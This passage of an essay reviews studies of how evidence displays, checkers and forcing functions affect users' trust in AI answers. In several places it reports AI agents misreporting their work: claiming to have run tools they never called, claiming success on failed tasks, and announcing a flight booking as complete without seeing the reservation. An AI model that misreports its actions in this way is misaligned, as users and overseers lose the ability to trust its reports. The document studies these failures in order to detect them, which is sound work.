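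Contradictions within an explanation also made people more careful. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

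This result somewhat supports displaying a tool's output beside the answer, where it would contradict a misreported figure. But seven in ten participants accepted an answer that contradicted itself within one paragraph, so many users would probably overlook two swapped digits.

Other displays of an AI system's work seem to make people more willing to agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), showing the AI's reasoning at length raised agreement with its recommendations from 88.7% to 90.7%. When participants knew they had relevant information that the AI lacked, agreement rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, even though they had reason to rely on it less. A short version of the reasoning had about the same effect. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that people interpreted the time a chatbot spent "thinking" as effort. People might also take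 a "ran code" line as a sign of effort, regardless of what the code did.

### A display that was always right

The largest effect comes from an experiment whose display effectively gave participants the answer. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate, while others were polished inventions with details such as a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text with no display, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a panel that listed sources and gave a count of verified claims, such as "5/5". They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

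| Display | True texts | Invented texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

Without a display, people couldn't tell the true texts from the invented ones, and the gap of −0.50 could easily be chance. With the panel, the gap was more than four points on a ten-point scale. But the researchers made the panel always correct, giving every true text a high score and every invented one a zero, because they wanted to study the display separately from the software that would have to produce it. They describe the result as an upper bound. It shows that people will believe a clear panel beside the text, but they might have believed a false one just as readily.

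The design also confounded display with topic. The only invented text shown with the panel was about matcha, while the true texts shown with it were about silk and quantum computing. If the matcha text was less convincing than the other invented texts, that difference would have widened the gap.

The results for the banner suggest that this could matter. The banner was the same on true and invented texts, so it couldn't help readers tell them apart, but the gap was still +1.66. Perhaps the banner made people read more critically and notice some of the inventions. Or the gap may have come from the topics, since the invented text with the banner was always about quantum computing and the true ones never were. Either explanation could also account for some of the 4.15 points with the panel, though probably not most of them. Only an experiment that paired every topic with every display could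 measure how much.

Zhang and colleagues tested the real scoring software separately on 200 AI answers, 41 of which an AI judge had marked as containing made-up information. The software works as follows:

1. It splits an answer into individual claims and searches the web for each one.
2. It gives more weight to reputable sources and to results that closely match the claim.
3. It has the model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict one another.

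The score was barely better than chance at identifying bad answers. Its AUC was 0.535, meaning that a randomly chosen good answer would score better than a randomly chosen bad one 53.5% of the time. Web evidence alone did no better than chance (0.470), partly because the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions. Comparing repeated answers worked somewhat better on its own (0.601).

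If an application turned the score into a high or low panel with the same AUC, the "high" panel would appear only 7 percentage points more often on good answers than on bad ones. If readers trusted this panel as much as participants trusted the perfect one, the gap between their ratings of true and invented texts would, by a rough calculation, shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3, and they would rate many of the invented texts highly.

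A "ran code" marker should be much more reliable than this score, because the application reads it from a record instead of inferring it from the web. But the marker only shows that code ran. It doesn't show whether the claims are true, as the panel in the experiment did.

### When the record is incomplete

Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to photographs and videos, recording who made them and how they were edited. The signature protects the history much like the one on an execution receipt. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues tested how 595 people in the US and UK responded to such histories on social media posts. The histories often made people doubt deceptive images, especially when a history showed that an image combined several others.

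The researchers also tested incomplete and invalid histories. These changed how accurate people thought the images were, and in some cases led them to disbelieve images that weren't deceptive. Participants confused whether the record was intact with whether the image was true, much as people took the padlock to mean that a shop was honest. A genuine image can have a gap in its history, for example because somebody edited it in a program that doesn't support the standard.

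AI applications could cause the same confusion. A "No code was run for this answer" notice or a receipt that fails its check might lead people to reject correct answers. People's doubts about incomplete or invalid histories don't suggest that they would doubt a forged "ran code" line, because the forged line looks complete and has no visible sign of a problem.

Labels that identify an image or text as AI-made show its origin but not the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which such labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated images, and another in which they made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people.

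### Lower trust, the same amount of editing

Doubt about an AI answer also has to change what people do with it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually detailed evidence display on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. In each of two tasks, participants had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration, and they could ask a chatbot questions about the papers.

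For one task, the chatbot's answers had ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, which breaks each answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that appear to lack support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Participants had evidence available in both tasks, so the study compared a simple display with a detailed one.

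| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of final text to AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the model but had no measurable effect on how much of the draft they kept. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three explanations:

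- Learning a complicated interface took time and effort away from editing.
- Participants trusted the model less but may have trusted the system as a whole more, because they expected it to point out problems.
- The display may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so that the effects canceled out.

The participants' comments fit the first explanation best. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and the chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The interface was also cluttered on a laptop screen. People who became familiar with PaperTrail in everyday work might use it more effectively, though they would often be short of time too.

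With only 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on editing. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some had rushed or typed gibberish, but others said the slow system kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding the second group makes the display look easier to use than it was, since slowness was one of its main problems.

Another weakness of the reliance measure is that it counts how many words people changed but doesn't assess whether the changes were improvements. Someone who kept a correct sentence and someone who kept a false one would get the same score, so the experiment can't measure discernment. Leaving most of the draft alone could have been reasonable if most of it was accurate.

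PaperTrail's flags could also be wrong, because AI models extracted and matched the claims. If a claim was flagged as unsupported, the chatbot might have made a mistake, or PaperTrail might have missed the supporting passage. The researchers point out that users can't easily tell which, and think this may be part of why their behavior didn't change.

### What the experiments measured

These experiments answer different questions, so their results can't simply be added together.

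| Study | What people did | Could the display mislead them? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rated their trust | Yes, some links were random | Citations raised trust slightly |
| Warren and colleagues | Rated accuracy and trust | Yes, wrong answers could have a high-confidence label | Small effects |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rated whether texts were factual | No, the panel was always right | Large improvement in discernment |
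| Feng and colleagues | Judged accuracy and trust | Yes, a gap in the record could cast doubt on an honest image | More doubt about deceptive images, and sometimes about honest ones |
| Kim and colleagues | Chose an answer | Partly: wrong answers had sources too, but the sources were good | Moderate improvement in discernment |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Rated their trust and edited a draft | Yes, the software could mismatch claims | Lower trust, no measurable change in editing |

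The experiment that asked for ratings and had a perfect display found the largest improvement. The experiment most like everyday work, with a fallible display and a deadline, found no change in behavior. These results are consistent with ratings and perfect displays exaggerating the benefit, but the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and designs, so the comparison can't prove it.

Trust ratings sometimes predict behavior reasonably well. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers, 70% of them correct, with different kinds of supporting information. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), but their trust in the supporting information barely correlated with how many they accepted (0.06). Martin-Boyle and colleagues found a similar link between trust and reliance when participants had ordinary citations, but it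 disappeared when they used PaperTrail. An evidence display can therefore change how people's stated trust in an AI system relates to their use of its output, and a company that asked users only about trust would miss this.

None of the experiments tested how people act on a marker that is usually right but occasionally missing or forged. An AI company could study missing markers much as Google studied the EV badge, by hiding the "ran code" line from a random 1% of users. It could then use the runtime's records to find answers that reported a result from a tool that never ran, and compare how often each group copied those answers, questioned them or asked for the calculation again. If the marker works, users who can see it should challenge the fabricated answers more often than users who can't, without challenging more of the real ones.

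## Designs that depend less on the user's attention

If such a test showed that few people use the "ran code" line, the company could have software do more of the checking. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that requires the least from the user, and shows how each would handle an assistant that never queried the sales database but reports a total of $412,000.

| Design | What the user sees | What the user has to do |
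|---|---|---|
| Block or rewrite the answer | A message that no query ran, or a new answer based on a real query | Nothing |
| Warn only on a mismatch | A warning beside the $412,000 | Read the warning and respond |
| Link each figure to its source | A figure without a link | Notice that the link is missing |
| Offer a rerun | A "run again" button with no query behind it | Decide to click |
| Force a pause or a guess | The answer, after a delay or a question | Think |

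### Blocking or rewriting the answer

The runtime can hold back an answer while software compares it with the record of tool calls. If the answer reports a query that never ran, the application can replace the answer with an error message or return it to the model with an instruction to run the query.

Companies already sell similar filters, although these compare an answer with source documents instead of a record of tool calls. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, scores how well an answer matches its sources and blocks answers that score below a threshold. Developers can also log a problem without blocking the answer, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*.

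Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an optional preview feature that rewrites the answer. In one example, the model's answer gives the interest rate as 5%, but the source gives it as 4.5% as of July 2024. The feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This fixes the number but omits the date, so the user can't tell that the rate may be outdated. Rewriting also needs a correct value to copy, so it could repair a misreported result but not a fabricated execution, which has no result.

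Returning the answer to the model avoids that problem. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes software that messages a programming agent when it tries to finish, telling it to run what it changed and read the output, or to write "unverified" if it can't. Like the status line that Sethi and colleagues tested, this gives the model something acceptable to write when it has no result.

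The decision to accept an answer should depend on the runtime's record, not on a marker the model writes. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared the two approaches on two-step tasks. Software that relied on the model's own progress marker ended 114 of 336 sessions correctly. It ended 62 sessions early because the model left the marker out, and 8 because the model wrote "COMPLETED" too soon. Software that checked the actual state of the task ended 164 sessions correctly. Some of the gain may have come from removing the extra reporting instructions, which only the models in the marker version had to follow.

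The main danger of blocking is that it can hide true answers. *PCM* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' messages against execution records. The system proved 76 of 78 ordinary honest claims, but of 35 true messages with unusual formatting, it proved only 5 and rejected 18. Some of the rejected messages gave a whole number as "12000.0", and others wrote a file's path differently from the record. The checker in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) was right in only 2 of the 518 cases where it recommended blocking an agent's claim to have finished a task. It was only allowed to give advice, so its mistakes blocked nothing.

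The record can also be incomplete. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes tests in which a tool carried out an action but its reply was lost. If an assistant pays a bill but the bank's confirmation never arrives, and the application tells the user that no payment took place, the user may pay twice. The application should say that the outcome is unknown. If the assistant tries again, the runtime should reuse the first attempt's identifier so the bank can recognize the repeat.

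A filter that looks for phrases such as "I ran the query" would also miss made-up claims that don't mention a tool, which were common in the 3D-printing tests. To catch them, the software would have to recognize that the question needed a tool, which is harder than looking up a record.

### Warning only on a mismatch

A wrong warning does less harm than a wrong block because the user can still read the answer. The interface can therefore display a warning only when an answer doesn't match the record. Users then don't have to notice a missing marker, but the warnings have to be right often enough for people to keep reading them.

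That depends on how common fabrications are as well as on the quality of the checker. If *p* is the share of answers that are fabricated, *d* the share of fabrications that the checker detects and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Basu reports 91% detection and 4% false alarms. The table applies those rates to 10,000 answers.

| Answers that are fabricated | Correct warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
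|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 400 | 2% |
| 1% | 91 | 396 | 19% |
| 10% | 910 | 360 | 72% |

If 1% of answers are fabricated, users see more than four false warnings for every correct one, even though the checker classifies about 96% of answers correctly. This happens because 99% of answers are honest, and the 4% of those that the checker wrongly flags outnumber the fabrications it catches. For 90% of warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Maxwell's software flagged 38% of honest replies, so only about 2.5% of its warnings would be correct at this fabrication rate.

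These numbers are a reason not to interrupt people every time the checker finds a mismatch. Someone who reads 20 such answers a day would get about one warning a day, and roughly one warning a week would be correct. Users would probably soon click through full-page warnings, as they did with many of Chrome's certificate warnings. A short note beside the figure, such as "Doesn't match the query result: $421,000", takes less attention and lets the user judge the mismatch immediately.

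Interrupting the user makes more sense when mistakes have serious consequences or warnings are usually right. An application could reserve interruptions for payments and medical doses, for models that fabricate often, or for cases where the runtime has no record of any tool call. It could also delay the interruption until the user tries to send the figure to someone. Developers would have to revisit these choices with each new model, because if a model fabricates less, a larger share of the same warnings will be false alarms.

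Warnings can be useful even when most are false alarms. At the 1% rate, a user who investigates every warning makes about five checks for each fabrication found. If a check takes a minute and an invented figure in a budget would waste an hour, the warnings save time, as long as the user keeps checking after a run of false alarms.

Limiting a monitor's false alarms in advance helps only partly. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures. The researchers' monitor looks for signs of trouble such as unusually long output, unexpected screen changes and phrases like "going in circles". They used successful runs to set its threshold, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of such runs. The monitor caught 42.3% of the failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful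 runs.

The agent failed about one task in five, so roughly 61% of the alarms would be correct. If it failed only 1% of tasks, about 6% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Kumar and colleagues also tried sending the alarms to a stronger AI model, which made a new plan for the task. This raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305. A false alarm then uses some computing time but takes none of the user's attention, so this is a better use of an unreliable warning than showing it in a pop-up.

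### What people infer when there is no warning

With a quiet interface, people may also take the lack of a warning to mean that someone has checked the item. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can't examine every headline, so one without a warning may be verified or unchecked.

Their model shows why even a rational reader would trust an unlabeled headline more. Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are true and expects fact-checkers to label 40% of the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 true and 30 false ones would have no label. The reader should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled headline is true from 50% to about 63%. The new estimate is correct on average, but it also makes the 30 unlabeled false headlines more believable.

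In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some people saw a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" label on half of the false ones. The labels modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them and made the unlabeled ones seem somewhat more accurate. In a second experiment, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* gives the results for false headlines.

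| Labels in use | Would share a false headline labeled "FALSE" | Would share a false headline with no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines and "TRUE" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, because people could then see that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines. Many participants who saw only warnings thought the unlabeled headlines had been verified, and far fewer thought so when there were also "TRUE" labels. The experiment measured what people said they would share, so the effect on real sharing may differ.

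AI warnings have the same ambiguity whenever the checker covers only part of what the assistant does. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions with calculations and 1,000 with web searches, and 5% of the answers in each group are fabricated. The checker covers only calculations and performs at Basu's rates. Among answers without a warning, about 0.5% of the calculations and 5% of the searches are fabricated. Both look the same on the screen, so a user who has seen the warnings work on calculations may well trust the searches just as much.

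The equivalent of the "TRUE" label would be a line such as "Matches the query result" on every answer that passes the check. But users would then see markers constantly, which a quiet interface was meant to avoid, and they may read "matches" as "correct". If the checker covers most answers, it would be better to label only the exceptions, for example with "This search was not checked", so that users see few labels and each one is accurate.

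### Linking each figure to its output

A link lets the user quickly check one figure. Clicking on $421,000 could open the query result with that number highlighted, so the user wouldn't have to search a long log for it. The display could also put the original value directly below the figure, so the user could spot swapped digits without clicking.

For this to work, the application has to tie the exact figure in the answer to an exact place in the output. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a strict way to do so:

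1. Software extracts the claims from the finished answer by fixed rules and gives each one an identifier.
2. It records where the claim appears in the answer and which passage of the tool's output supports it.
3. It stores a hash and the position of that passage, and ties them to the particular run.
4. A checker later repeats these steps and rejects the link if someone has changed the passage or moved the link to another claim or run.

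The software also calculates the share of required claims that have supporting evidence. An application could use that number to report "4 of 5 figures come from the query", so the user would know that one figure has no source.

An even safer design would have the model write a placeholder, such as "last quarter's total", which the application would replace with the number from the query result. The model could then no longer swap digits, but it could still choose the wrong result or describe it wrongly.

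People rarely open links, as Kim and colleagues found with sources. Users also have to notice when a figure has no link. An unlinked figure may be easier to spot than a missing "ran code" line if the figures around it all have links, but it will look normal in an answer that contains only one number.

A link to the output also can't show that a program computed the wrong thing, as in the shop owner's average. A link to the calculation might, especially if the application showed that it had divided $300 by 6.

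### Running the computation again

A rerun button lets the user test the result without reading any code. The application saves the program and its input, reruns the program on that input in the sandbox and compares the new output with the figure in the answer.

A button that runs the script in the model's answer can directly expose a fabricated result. If the model never ran the script, the button runs it for the first time, and the output will probably differ from the invented one. If the model wrote no script, the application can show that there is nothing to run.

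Software can rerun calculations without the user clicking anything. Basu proposes that when the runtime can't record an agent's tool calls, the checking software repeat the agent's arithmetic and data processing and compare the results. Together with the software's other checks, such as reopening cited web pages, this adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Automatic reruns would suit short calculations, and users could click a button to rerun those that take minutes or cost money.

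Reruns work only for tools that should give the same result twice. A share price changes between runs, and web search results may too, so a different result doesn't show that the first one was invented. Repeating an action can also do damage. Rerunning a tool that sends email, for example, would send the message again. Applications should therefore offer reruns only for tools that read or calculate.

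A rerun also repeats any mistake in the program, so the shop owner's script would return $50 every time. A more useful button would run the same program on an example small enough to check by hand. With two orders, one containing three items, the owner could work out the right average and see that the program's answer is wrong.

### Making the user pause or decide first

The most demanding designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, deliberately interrupt quick judgments and make users think before they continue.

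*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them, using data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

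| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% |

The forcing versions reduced over-reliance but barely changed the overall score, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, people accepted correct advice about 72% of the time in the ordinary versions and 67% in the forcing ones. Discernment would then have risen from about 8 points to 19, even though people made no more correct choices in total. People with no AI advice still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong, choosing correctly 49% of the time.

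The benefit was smaller on a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, where over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those people liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones.

A pause may work better if it appears only when someone is likely to be careless. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each question. The ratings predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

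The researchers then tested a pause with people answering science questions. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the assistant's. When their trust was above 8, they had to wait 10 seconds before making a final choice. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the researchers showed a 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice, hoping people would take good advice more seriously, but it made little difference.

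When trust was high, a short explanation of why the advice might be wrong also reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The explanation helped less when it appeared with every answer, which is another reason to use interruptions sparingly.

An AI company would find this hard to copy because participants reported their trust after every question and learned immediately whether they had been right, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behavior instead, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

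Questions that prompt people to think have a weaker record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. One prompt asked about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People who got the assumptions prompt overlooked fewer errors than those who got the "what if" prompt, but neither group did significantly better than people who got no prompt. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback. Participants considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, although the group that got it missed the most errors.

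Satisfaction is a poor guide to what works, but it affects whether people keep using a product. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They also rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Srinivasan and Thomason report no satisfaction ratings for their pauses, and participants paid for a 15-minute study may tolerate delays that would annoy someone at work.

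A pause is much easier to justify when it appears only after a mismatch than when it appears on every answer, because it takes up much less of the user's time. If 1% of answers are fabricated and every answer comes with a 10-second pause, a user waits about 17 minutes for each fabrication encountered. If the pause appears only on answers that Basu's checker flags, the wait falls to less than a minute for each fabrication flagged.

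Asking people to decide first is less practical when they use an assistant because they can't do the calculation themselves, such as adding up 5,000 rows. But many people could give a rough guess. A shop owner who expects an average order of about $100 would probably question an answer of $50, an error that comparing the answer with the program's output would not catch.

### Why passive markers are still worth keeping

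Even with these designs, a passive marker that leads to a full record is still worth having. Most people may never open the record, but a few will, and what they find can help everyone else. Auditors can use it to sample an agent's work, journalists to test a company's claims, and developers to find out why a tool keeps failing.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* found a false booking by comparing what an agent wrote with its tool calls. The agent wrote that it could see a page of reservation details, but it had never taken the snapshot it needed to see the page. It then added two flights to a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. A marker for the calendar tool would have been accurate, and a user who opened the calendar would have found the flights, so only the record of tool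 calls showed that the agent had never seen the reservation page.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) audited a small system by rechecking all ten code fixes that its AI agents had reported. It could not confirm four of them in the file the agents named, although a search of the whole codebase found matching code for two of those four. The reports had seemed easy to check because they specified where each fix should be.

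When a fault affects many users, one careful person can be enough to expose it. Suppose a broken search tool leads an assistant to invent results for 5,000 people, and one user in 1,000 opens the record. The chance that at least one of them opens it is more than 99%. One user found the CrewAI fault in a similar way, through monitoring software. A report like that can lead to a fix for every user.

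The same argument applies only weakly to one-off fabrications. If an assistant makes up one company's sales total, nobody outside the company will see the answer, and the person who asked may be the only one who could check it. Even when many users encounter the same fault, the person who looks has to recognize the problem and report it, and the developer has to respond.

Expert checkers also need the tool's input, output and any errors, plus a way to export the record, which a "ran code" line doesn't provide. An AI application could keep these details out of the answer by putting them behind a small, neutral marker such as "View tool record", which doesn't imply that the answer is right.
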